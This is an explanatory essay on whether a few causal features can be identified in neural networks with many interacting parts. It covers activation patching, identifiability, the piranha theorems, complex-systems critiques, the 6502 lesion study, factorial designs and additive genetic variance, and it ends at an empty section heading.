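# Identifying a Few Causal Features in Models with Many Interacting Parameters

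## Interventions, interactions and identification: the background

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its parameters are the numbers that determine what those operations do. An automatic training procedure sets these parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers therefore control how a model learns without choosing what it learns.

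Much of the field's work tries to explain a model's behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, by finding a handful of internal features that cause it. Such a small set may not exist, because the parts of a network interact, so the effect of changing one part depends on the state of the others. Networks have millions to trillions of parameters, and nobody has a list of these interactions for any large model. An experiment on one part therefore measures that part's own contribution mixed with the contributions of combinations nobody has examined. Researchers disagree about how much they can still learn from such measurements.

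### The network as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In most sciences the diagram is a guess that researchers try to confirm. For a neural network it comes with the program, since the code states which numbers go into computing which others. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small example:

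H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are activations, the intermediate values that the network computes. Once the input is fixed, nothing is random, so the same change always gives the same result.

An intervention overrides one of these equations. To set H₁ to a value h, usually written do(H₁ = h), the researcher replaces f₁ with the constant h, leaves f₂ and f₃ alone and computes the remaining variables. As McGrath and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect*, this removes the arrows into H₁ from the graph and keeps the arrows out of it. Any change in Y must then be caused by the change to H₁.

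A component is a part of the network that a researcher can change on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, call the size of the parts a study works with "granularity". A feature, by contrast, is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so that moving the activations along it makes the property stronger or weaker.

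The word "feature" is used in different senses, which can mislead. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and causally influences it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the word to any subspace of a representation and leave the subspace's meaning to be established by further evidence, so a feature in their sense may have no causal effect.

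A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The program defines the graph of the whole network, but a circuit is a hypothesis about which part of that graph matters for the behaviour.

Most current language models are transformers, and their layout bears on everything that follows. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. All of these components take their input from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

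h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ [Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)], summing over k = 1, …, ℓ

where h₀ represents the input text and h′ₖ is the stream just after layer k's attention heads have added their output. This looks encouraging for anyone in search of separate causes, because every component contributes its own term to a sum. But the hₖ₋₁ inside the brackets already contains the output of every earlier layer, and the functions applied to it are not linear. Change one early term and the later terms change too. The outputs add up; the effects of changing them generally do not.

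Superposition is a further complication. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A single neuron then contributes to several unrelated features, so changing it disturbs all of them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers have seen many neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, but their survey cites work in which polysemanticity arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

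### Activation patching

The most common intervention in this literature is activation patching, which compares three runs of the same network. The clean run uses an input that produces the behaviour being studied, and the corrupted run uses a second, usually similar input that does not. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in one of the two inputs again, replaces a chosen component's activation with its value from the other run, and lets the network compute everything downstream.

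To put a number on the result, the researcher needs a score g for the behaviour. When the patch carries clean activations into a corrupted run, a common summary is the share of the lost behaviour that comes back:

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

Zero means the patch restored nothing, and one means it restored everything. Asiaee also sets values below zero to zero and values above one to one. This keeps the statistics simple but loses some information, because a component that works against the behaviour gets the same zero as a component that does nothing.

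Cirillo and colleagues, for example, took a vision transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequency spectrum and ran it on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and a recording of rain. It classified both correctly. They then ran it on the rain again, but replaced the output of the MLP in the first block with the output saved from the vacuum-cleaner run. The logit (raw score) for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction switched. They repeated the test on the other blocks, one at a time, and found that replacing the MLP output in any one of the first three blocks was enough to switch the prediction.

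Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the prediction. That seems right for this pair of recordings, in the sense that each of the three patches is sufficient on its own. But testing each patch alone doesn't show what two would do together. Their effects might add up, or the second might change almost nothing once the first is in place.

Patching can also run the other way. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda call patching from clean to corrupted "denoising", which shows what restores a behaviour, and patching from corrupted to clean "noising", which shows what breaks it. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, describes noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. Interactions can make the two tests disagree about the same component,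 since the effect of patching it may depend partly on the state of the other components.

### What an interaction does to a measured effect

A toy function with two on–off inputs is enough to show the problem:

y = x₁ + x₂ + 4·x₁·x₂

| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

Switching x₁ on raises y by 1 when x₂ is off and by 5 when x₂ is on. The interaction is the difference between those effects, 4, which is the coefficient of the product x₁x₂.

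Now suppose a researcher can switch x₁ but does not control x₂, or does not know that x₂ matters. If x₂ is on in a share p of the test cases, regardless of the setting of x₁, the average effect of x₁ is 1 + 4p. This is 3 when p = 0.5 and 1.4 when p = 0.1. Both measurements are correct, but each includes an interaction the researcher has not listed, weighted by how often x₂ was on. A second laboratory with different test inputs could therefore report less than half the effect without anyone having made a mistake.

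Real evaluations have the same dependence. In one test that Asiaee analyses, the evaluator swaps each variable of a proposed explanation, with probability p, for its value on another input, and checks whether the network and the explanation still agree. Asiaee points out that p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 are different claims, because the first requires agreement under mild disturbance and the second under severe disturbance. Readers can't tell which p lies behind a single reported score unless the evaluator states it.

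A third variable could alter the interaction between two others, a fourth could alter that effect, and so on. Any function of n on–off variables can be written as a sum of products, with one coefficient for each subset of the variables. Two variables need four coefficients (0, 1, 1 and 4 in the toy function), and each added variable doubles the number.

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a test subject, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Suppose each of the 144 heads is either intact or patched. There are then:

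- 144 experiments on single heads;
- 10,296 experiments on pairs;
- 487,344 experiments on triples;
- about 2.2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all.

At a billion runs a second, testing every subset of heads would take roughly 7 × 10²⁶ years. That would cover only one input and one replacement value per head, without the MLPs, in a model far smaller than those now in use.

These counts rule out testing every combination, but they don't determine how many of the coefficients are large. If nearly all of them are close to zero, a short list of causes could still be accurate, and the difficulty is then finding the few that matter.

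### Identifiability and hidden causes

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the permitted evidence and stated assumptions determine its value uniquely. If two models agree on all the evidence a method could collect but differ in the quantity, it is not identifiable, and more data of the same kind will not help. Joshi and colleagues add two terms that interpretability research has begun to borrow. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. Often a method can identify only the class, not which of its members is true.

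Suppose each input of the toy function is on half the time, independently of the other, and the researcher measures only the average effect of each. Both effects equal 3. The function y = 3x₁ + 3x₂, which has no interaction, gives the same two averages, so average single-variable effects do not identify the interaction, however precisely anyone measures them. Switching x₁ on while holding x₂ at 0 would distinguish the two functions, because it gives 1 in the toy function and 3 in the one without an interaction.

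In most sciences the usual obstacle to identification is hidden confounding, where an unmeasured variable affects both of the variables under study. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the basic case. If w influences both u and v, then u and v are statistically dependent when w is unobserved, even if neither affects the other. Observing w removes that dependence.

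*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) gives an example in which observational data cannot determine the effect of an intervention. The data are a table of how often two yes-or-no variables, D and B, occur together. B is present in 78 of every 112 cases without D and in 54 of every 144 cases with it. If D causes B and the two have no common cause, introducing D lowers the probability of B from about 70% to 37.5%. But a model in which B causes D fits the table equally well, and in that model introducing D has no effect on B. We cannot tell from the table which model is right, however large the sample.

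Unmeasured common causes are a constant problem for scientists who study intermediate causes. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (2019) describes how neurons contribute to the path from stimulus to behaviour as arguably the most popular question in systems neuroscience. But an experimenter who records some neurons can seldom rule out that unrecorded ones drive both the recorded activity and the behaviour. Statistical methods for such data have to assume, to some degree, that there are no such hidden causes. For instance, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators* (2023) relies on "sequential ignorability", roughly the assumption that no unmeasured cause links the treatment, the intermediate variable and the outcome. The paper acknowledges that this assumption cannot be tested directly with the observed data.

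Neural networks are largely free of this difficulty. Researchers with access to the parameters can read every activation and set it to any value, as often as they like. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the small-scale variables so precisely. McGrath and colleagues call the situation almost the opposite of real-world causal analysis, because the causal model is known with certainty, down to single parameters, but is enormous and its variables are unlabelled.

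Researchers lose this advantage if they only observe the model. Suppose that the activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues note that an earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both these activations and the refusal, in which case the activations predict refusal without causing it. This is ordinary confounding, though in a system with no hidden variables, and the remedy is to intervene. They argue that even a successful intervention shows only that changing these activations alters refusal under the tested conditions, not that they are *the* mechanism of refusal.

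They are even more sceptical of counterfactual claims, which are about what the model would have done on one particular prompt under an intervention nobody carried out. They call such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a precisely stated edit to a particular component, since anyone with the model can rerun the prompt with the edit in place. The worry is stronger for a claim about a concept, such as "had the model registered the request as harmful", because the researcher first has to know which edit corresponds to the concept.

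### What full access leaves open

Researchers still have to choose their variables. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, accept that the network's computation graph is the full causal graph, but point out that it is too large to serve as an explanation, so any useful account must group or select parts of it. Neurons are convenient because researchers can go through them one by one. Directions that do not line up with neurons often correspond better to single concepts, but finding them takes additional trained models or other tools. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find no natural division of the network, since single neurons and single attention heads both tend to respond to several kinds of feature. The choice of variables also affects how interactions appear, because the same computation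 can look complicated in one set of variables and fairly simple in another.

Researchers must also choose a replacement value, because an activation has no neutral "off" setting. They can use zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal operation, in which case later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. Using values from another input avoids the crudest form of this problem, but the result then depends on which input is used. Heimersheim and Nanda warn in the web version of their guide that different corrupted prompts give different information. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared several metrics and corruption methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that these choices could lead to different interpretability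 results. They also found tentative evidence that some corruption methods push a model outside its normal range of behaviour.

The last choice is which combinations to test, because testing all of them is impossible even for the heads of GPT-2 small. One view is that interactions are so widespread that searching for single causes mostly finds artefacts of the chosen inputs and replacement values. Another is that a few causes produce most of each behaviour, so researchers can safely leave nearly all combinations untested. A third is that researchers should look for causes at a higher level of description, where many entangled small variables merge into a few large ones. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction describes when such a merger is faithful.

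## The view that interactions defeat the search for single causes

Sceptics about single causes mostly argue from other sciences, where researchers have decades of results from looking for the causes of one outcome. The most precise version of the argument comes from statistics. In *The piranha problem*, Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2022) ask how many variables can have a large effect on the same outcome. The title compares large effects to piranhas, which, according to folk belief, kill one another when many are kept in one tank. A stable system can have some large effects, but not many, because they would interfere with one another.

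Their targets are claims by social scientists that menstrual cycles, droughts, shark attacks and local college football results all affect how people vote. If these effects were all large, the effect of a football defeat could depend on whether there had been a recent shark attack. The same problem arises with x₁ in the toy function, but here there are dozens of other variables.

### The piranha theorems

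Let X₁, …, Xₚ be possible causes of an outcome y, and let S be the sum of |corr(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)| over all i ≠ j, which measures how strongly the causes are correlated with one another. Tosh and colleagues start from a known result, Van der Corput's inequality:

Σᵢ |corr(Xᵢ, y)| ≤ √(p + S)

To prove this, we rescale every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a correlation is the average of a product. We then flip the sign of any Xᵢ that correlates negatively with y, and call the results Zᵢ. The left-hand side is now the average of y·(Z₁ + … + Zₚ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of y is 1, so the left-hand side is at most the square root of the average of (Z₁ + … + Zₚ)². Expanding the square gives p terms Zᵢ², which average 1 each, and cross terms ZᵢZⱼ, which average at most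 |corr(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)| each. Their sum is at most p + S.

If every cause has a correlation of at least τ with y, ignoring signs, rearranging the inequality gives

S ≥ p(τ²p − 1)

So a large number of strong causes must be correlated with one another. If the causes are uncorrelated, S is zero and p is at most 1/τ². For τ = 0.3, that means at most 11 causes.

Tosh and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared correlations:

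Σᵢ corr(Xᵢ, y)² ≤ λ_max

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations among the causes. It equals 1 when the causes are uncorrelated and p when they are all copies of one variable. For uncorrelated causes, the squared correlations therefore sum to at most 1, which gives the same limit of 11.

A similar limit holds for mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between two variables, including nonlinear dependence. If an outcome carries H bits of information, at most H/α mutually independent variables can each share α bits with it. For example, whether a model refuses a request is a yes-or-no outcome that carries at most 1 bit, so at most ten independent variables could each share 0.1 bit with it.

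Fairly weak correlations between the causes can be enough to escape these limits. For 1,000 causes to each have a correlation of τ = 0.3 with the outcome, the correlations between them need to average only about 0.09. The required average approaches τ² as the number of causes grows, and Tosh and colleagues construct an example that shows the bound is essentially tight. This weakens the argument when it is applied to neural networks. The components of a transformer all read from the same residual stream, so their activations will seldom be uncorrelated, and quite weak correlations allow any number of moderately strong causes. The theorem is much more restrictive for very strong causes, since at τ = 0.7 the required average approaches 0.49.

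The limit also loosens when studies measure slightly different outcomes, as interpretability studies often do. A corollary in the same paper shows that if any two of the outcomes have a correlation of at least 0.99, the maximum number of uncorrelated causes that can each reach 0.3 rises from 11 to 39.

### A hundred unnoticed stimuli

Tosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with an influential experiment from 1996. Students unscrambled sentences, and the experimenters secretly timed them as they walked away. Students whose sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "lonely", walked 13% more slowly on average than the control group. The result later failed to replicate, but Tosh and colleagues assume it is real to see what would follow.

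If a few unnoticed words can do this, so presumably can a ringing phone or a newspaper on a nearby table. They therefore imagine 100 such stimuli, each with two equally likely states that differ by 13% in walking speed. Each stimulus shifts the logarithm of speed up or down by 0.5 × log(1.13), or about 0.061. If the stimuli are independent their variances add, and the total has a standard deviation of

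0.5 × √100 × log(1.13) = 0.61

A shift of one standard deviation multiplies or divides walking speed by e^0.61, or about 1.8. With 1,000 stimuli the factor would be 6.9. People's walking speed does not double or halve for reasons they never notice, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Tosh and colleagues see four ways out:

- **The stimuli interact**, so that their combined effect varies less than the separate effects would suggest. An effect of 13% in one experiment might then be −18% in another setting, and there may be no stable effect to find.
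- **The effects are much smaller.** At 1% each, 100 stimuli give a factor of only 1.05. Existing studies would then have been far too small to measure them.
- **There are far fewer stimuli.** Ten effects of 13% give a factor of about 1.2, but it would be odd if unnoticed words in a sentence puzzle were one of the ten.
- **A few effects are large and the rest form a long tail of tiny ones.** Most studies should then find an effect close to zero.

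In the published version of *The piranha problem*, Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2025) add that several of the variables may be measuring the same thing.

Sceptics about interpretability favour the interaction explanation. But a few large causes and many small ones would avoid the absurd total just as well, which is what researchers looking for a short list of causes hope to find. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

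The example also depends on knowing that walking speed is fairly stable. Tosh and colleagues make the same kind of assumption in a second example, with 20 independent inputs that each shift a yes-or-no outcome by 0.5 on the logistic scale. If all 20 pushed in the same direction, they could move the outcome's probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Tosh and colleagues call this unrealistic for voting or marketing, where nobody can predict an individual's behaviour so accurately. But such large effects are quite ordinary in a neural network. In the vacuum-cleaner experiment described earlier, replacing the output of one MLP raised a logit by more than 7. The theorems still hold for networks, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the outcome, but we can't dismiss a large combined effect in a network as unrealistic.

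### Correlations and interventions

The limit on strong causes also helps anyone looking for a few of them. If the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small were uncorrelated, at most 11 could have a correlation of 0.3 or more with any given behaviour, so a full list of them would be short. The theorem doesn't guarantee that there are any, though, because the squared correlations could add up to much less than 1.

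For independent on–off causes in a deterministic system, that sum is the share of the outcome's variance that the separate effects explain when added together, and interactions account for the rest. (Geneticists call the corresponding share additive variance.) In the toy function y = x₁ + x₂ + 4·x₁·x₂, with each input on half the time, the separate effects explain 82% of the variance, even though the interaction's coefficient is four times that of either input alone. So a list of single causes can explain most of the variance even when an interaction is large.

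The separate effects of the variables can also explain very little of the variance in the output. Suppose an output is 1 only when ten independent switches are all on. If each switch is on half the time, each has a correlation of about 0.03 with the output, and the ten separate effects together explain about 1% of the variance. In a parity function, where the output depends on whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, the separate effects explain none of the variance.

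As with the toy function, the result depends on the test inputs. If each of the ten switches is on 90% of the time, its correlation with the output rises to 0.24, and the switches' separate effects explain 59% of the variance instead of 1%. Whether interactions dominate a network can therefore also depend on the inputs.

The theorems also concern correlations across many cases, whereas activation patching changes a component on one particular input. Nothing varies on a fixed input, so there are no correlations to limit. When all ten switches are on, turning off any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0, so all ten have the largest possible effect at once. The same would be true of ten thousand switches wired the same way. But if nine of the ten switches are each on half the time, turning off the tenth changes the output in only 1 case out of 512.

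The piranha limit does apply in interpretability when a researcher patches many components at random, independently of one another. The average effect of each patch is then proportional to the correlation between that patch and the output. If studies found 50 components that each had a large average effect under such patching, at least some of the results would be wrong. The same 50 findings would not contradict one another if they came from patching single components on selected prompts, but the effects might not persist on other prompts.

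### Too many parts to track, too few to average

In the online post *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park (2022) draws on ecology to make the argument. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following its molecules, because the effects of a vast number of separate collisions average out. Park quotes *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, by Beckage and colleagues, which classes most ecological systems as "small-to-middle-number systems". These have too many organisms for anyone to track, but the organisms interact mostly with their neighbours, so the details do not average out as they do in a gas. Ecologists can predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy. In a reply to a reader, Park suggests that a theory of neural networks would face much the same problem.

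Park also takes a stronger idea from Beckage and colleagues, computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so that the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run. The solar system is not like this, since astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without waiting. Beckage and colleagues give three reasons why ecosystems often are:

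- nobody can list the relevant features of a niche in advance;
- ecological communities are complex;
- they can produce new kinds of state, such as new niches.

Park thinks all three probably apply to a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) acting in its environment. If so, studying its circuits probably would not predict its behaviour better than running it and watching. Coarse models might still make reliable but narrow predictions. For instance, Fisher's principle correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have equal numbers of male and female offspring, but this is only one of their many traits.

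Park argues by analogy and offers no measurements from a neural network. The argument is also about predicting what a system will do, not finding what caused something it has already done. Beckage and colleagues themselves say that ecologists can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. Patching experiments also explain behaviour in hindsight, since the researcher runs the model first and then looks for the cause. Irreducibility would stop researchers from applying the result to situations they have not tested, which is a serious problem for safety work, but it would not stop them from finding the cause.

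Two readers, Erik and Beren, replied that coarse predictions may be all that safety requires. Erik's example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who found a search procedure in a similar chess program, and a function that gave winning positions high values, could guess that it would play well. Beren thought that full access to the network should make interpretability much easier than neuroscience. He also disputed Park's main cautionary tale, the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of a brain. Park attributed the project's failure to irreducibility, but Beren thought bad management and excessive ambition could explain it equally well.

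Park accepted that targeted edits to a network might work, as gene editing sometimes does, but expected them to have unforeseen side effects and require a lot of trial and error. This prediction is the most relevant one for the search for causes, and researchers can test it. If interactions are strong, an edit that works on the inputs used to develop it should often have different effects on other inputs.

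### The complex-systems critique

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue more broadly that AI models are complex systems, in which "countless weak nonlinear connections" link huge numbers of components and the whole has properties that a few of the parts would not have. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers should likewise start from patterns across many neurons instead of building up from individual circuits.

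This picture differs from Park's, although both lead to scepticism about circuits. If the connections are countless and weak, a network is more like a gas than a forest, and descriptions based on averages should work well. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore optimistic about high-level methods, whereas Park expects coarse models to yield only narrow predictions. In terms of the piranha argument, Hendrycks and Hiscott's network has many small effects, and Park's has strong local interactions. The two accounts can't both be right about the same network, and neither side cites a measurement that would decide between them.

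Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If that were possible, they suggest, the model could probably have been far smaller. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against a short explanation of one behaviour, since most of the weights may have little to do with it.

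Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and that a compressed explanation leaves those situations out. Risks often arise in the same situations. A list of five components might explain why a model refuses in 95% of the cases where it should, without predicting the 5% where it fails to refuse.

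They then cite earlier research, and two of their examples look like effects of interactions. In both, the role that researchers had assigned to part of a model held only under the original conditions. In a 2021 study, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, a language model, but when they used a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts accounted for the model's behaviour less well.

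Hendrycks and Hiscott's other examples have less to do with interactions. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. That would be a fault in the method even in a network without interactions. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. When researchers used SAEs to detect harmful intent in user inputs, they did worse than a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that the concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or that the network may have no neat set of human concepts at all. Their conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" therefore covers several methods that failed for different reasons,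 and only some of those failures support the case against single causes.

Proponents of this view also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and take this as evidence that the organisation of the parts matters more than any part alone. This robustness complicates experiments that remove one part at a time, because a component can contribute to a behaviour in normal operation even if the model still shows the behaviour without it.

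### Removing transistors one at a time

Nobody knows the right answer for a neural network in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors from microscope images, accurately enough for the simulated chip to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

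In one experiment they disabled every transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. The results were as follows:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is presumably off by one.)

The 186 transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A game fails to start if it happens to depend on a circuit with a disabled transistor. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

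The 1,560 transistors that stopped every game are a real-life version of the ten switches. Each one is necessary, so each has the largest effect the test can measure, and together they make up 44% of the chip. A list of all 1,560 causes would be correct but would explain very little. The 1,565 transistors that made no difference are just as hard to interpret. Some may have nothing to do with starting these games, while others may have had a substitute, and removing transistors one at a time doesn't distinguish the two cases. Testing every pair would have taken more than 6 million runs per game.

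The choice of replacement value matters here as well. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high so that it stayed on, though they describe this as removing the transistor. Holding the transistor off would have been an equally reasonable test and might have given different counts.

Other methods ran into similar trouble. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting it. They also found little or no correlation between most pairs of the 64 transistors they examined. Yet a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted very poorly how many would switch together, so looking only at pairs would have missed most of this joint structure.

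The chip can be understood through a short, accurate description, even though its parts interact constantly. Students learn how it works in terms of a few large units: one fetches an instruction, another decodes it, and an arithmetic unit operates on numbers held in registers. Jonas and Kording failed to find this description because they were testing single transistors against entire games, without a theory of what to look for. They say it would have helped to control exactly which code the processor was running, or to know beforehand that processors contain adders.

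Interpretability researchers already have some of that control, because they choose every input and can design prompts that differ in only one way. But they seldom know what to look for, such as an adder. Without that knowledge, they can correctly establish that a behaviour depends on a component and still misunderstand what the component does.

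## The view that a few causes carry most of each behaviour

Jonas and Kording couldn't test every pair of transistors, and interpretability researchers can't test every combination of attention heads. Engineers who run experiments on physical systems have the same problem, and they usually solve it by assuming that most combinations don't matter.

### Leaving out most combinations

In a factorial experiment, the experimenter sets several factors, such as temperature and pressure, to a low or a high value and measures the outcome for different combinations of settings. Seven factors have 128 possible combinations of settings. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) describes a standard design that covers all seven factors in 8 runs.

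The toy function y = x₁ + x₂ + 4·x₁·x₂ shows the price of this economy. Suppose an experimenter adds a third switch, x₃, which does nothing. The full experiment would take eight runs. A half-size design takes four, with x₃ on only when x₁ and x₂ have the same setting:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The average outcome is 3 when x₃ is on and 1 when it is off, so x₃ appears to have an effect of 2 even though it does nothing. This apparent effect comes entirely from the interaction between x₁ and x₂. Statisticians call the two effects aliased, meaning that they cannot be separated with this design.

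Experimenters accept the risk because they expect three regularities. Effect sparsity means only a few of the possible effects are large. Effect hierarchy means single factors tend to have larger effects than pairs, and pairs larger effects than triples. Effect heredity means an interaction is more likely to be large if its factors have large effects of their own. If all three hold, an unexpected effect of x₃ probably comes from x₃.

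Li measured these regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, and also found that most of the two-factor interactions distinguishable from noise were synergistic. This means that when the experimenter used the single factors to raise the outcome, the interaction raised it further, as it does in the toy function.

Li also examined the outcomes on a logarithmic scale, because the size of an interaction depends on the scale. If one factor doubles an output and another triples it, they interact on the original scale, but their effects add on the logarithmic one. Similarly, two components of a network can interact in their effect on a word's probability but not in their effect on its logit.

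These experiments are encouraging, but they are not a random sample of complex systems. Engineers usually test factors they already expect to matter, over ranges where the system works, whereas nobody selected the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small in that way.

### Additive variance from interacting genes

Genetics offers evidence from systems that nobody designed. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, conclude that the separate effects of genes typically account for more than half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for nearly all of it, even though genes interact through shared chemical pathways.

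Hill and colleagues draw part of their evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genetic variants, while fraternal twins share half on average. If the effects of variants simply add up, and twins are alike only because of their genes, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between fraternal twins. Interactions should make it more than twice as large, because fraternal twins often share only part of a combination of interacting variants. Across 86 traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. A shared upbringing lowers the ratio, so it could in principle hide the effect of interactions, but Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that the two effects would cancel so exactly.

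They then explain how interacting genes could produce this result. In one of their models, two genes have no effect on average and matter only in combination. Each gene has two variants (alleles), B or b and C or c, and everyone carries two copies of each gene. The trait has these values:

- 2a for people with BBCC or bbcc;
- 0 for people with BBcc or bbCC;
- a for everyone else.

Replacing b with B therefore raises the trait in people with CC and lowers it in people with cc. If all the alleles are equally common, the two effects cancel, so B has no average effect. But if C is rare, nearly everyone has cc, so B almost always lowers the trait. A model that adds up separate effects then works well, even though the genes interact in the same way as before.

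Let p and q be the frequencies of B and C, and let s = 2p(1 − p) and t = 2q(1 − q) be the shares of people who carry one copy of each allele. The additive share of the genetic variance is

(s + t − 4st) / (s + t − 3st)

The additive share is zero when both frequencies are 0.5, 0.43 when they are 0.3, and 0.88 when they are 0.1. In real populations, most variants have one rare allele, since new mutations start out rare and most disappear by chance. When Hill and colleagues averaged over the frequencies expected from mutation and chance alone in a population of 1,000, the additive share was 0.92.

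Redundancy is the main exception. Hill and colleagues also modelled a trait that stays the same as long as one of several genes has a working copy. Under the same assumptions, the additive share was 0.75 with two such genes but practically zero with 100. They reject this as a general model of inheritance because it cannot explain why relatives resemble each other as much as they do. No comparable evidence rules out redundancy in neural networks, whose components may well be able to substitute for one another.

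The evidence that variance is mostly additive is stronger than the evidence that allele frequencies explain why. If they do, crosses between inbred lines of maize, which have allele frequencies of one-half, should show much more non-additive variance than ordinary maize. Hill and colleagues report average additive shares of 0.50 and 0.57 for the two kinds of maize, a difference they call inconclusive.

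Non-additive variance is also not always small. *Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* (2023) examined dominance, an interaction between an animal's two copies of the same gene, in pigs, rats and mice. Dominance accounted for about a quarter of the genetic variance across 425 traits. The average for all traits in the study must be lower, because that figure excludes the other 159, in which dominance was negligible.

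*Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) distinguishes biological epistasis, in which variants interact at the molecular level, from statistical epistasis, in which their combined effect in a population differs from the sum of their individual effects. Biological epistasis can be abundant even when there is very little statistical epistasis. The review still warns that geneticists often take the additive model for granted.

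The same could be true of a network whose features are rarely active. Suppose each input of the toy function is on in only 1% of cases, independently of the other. The separate effects then explain 93% of the variance, up from 82% when each input is on half the time. But in the 1 case in 10,000 when both inputs are on, the best additive model predicts about 2.1, while the true output is 6. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument suggests that anyone worried about rare failures would care about those cases.

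### Thousands of small causes

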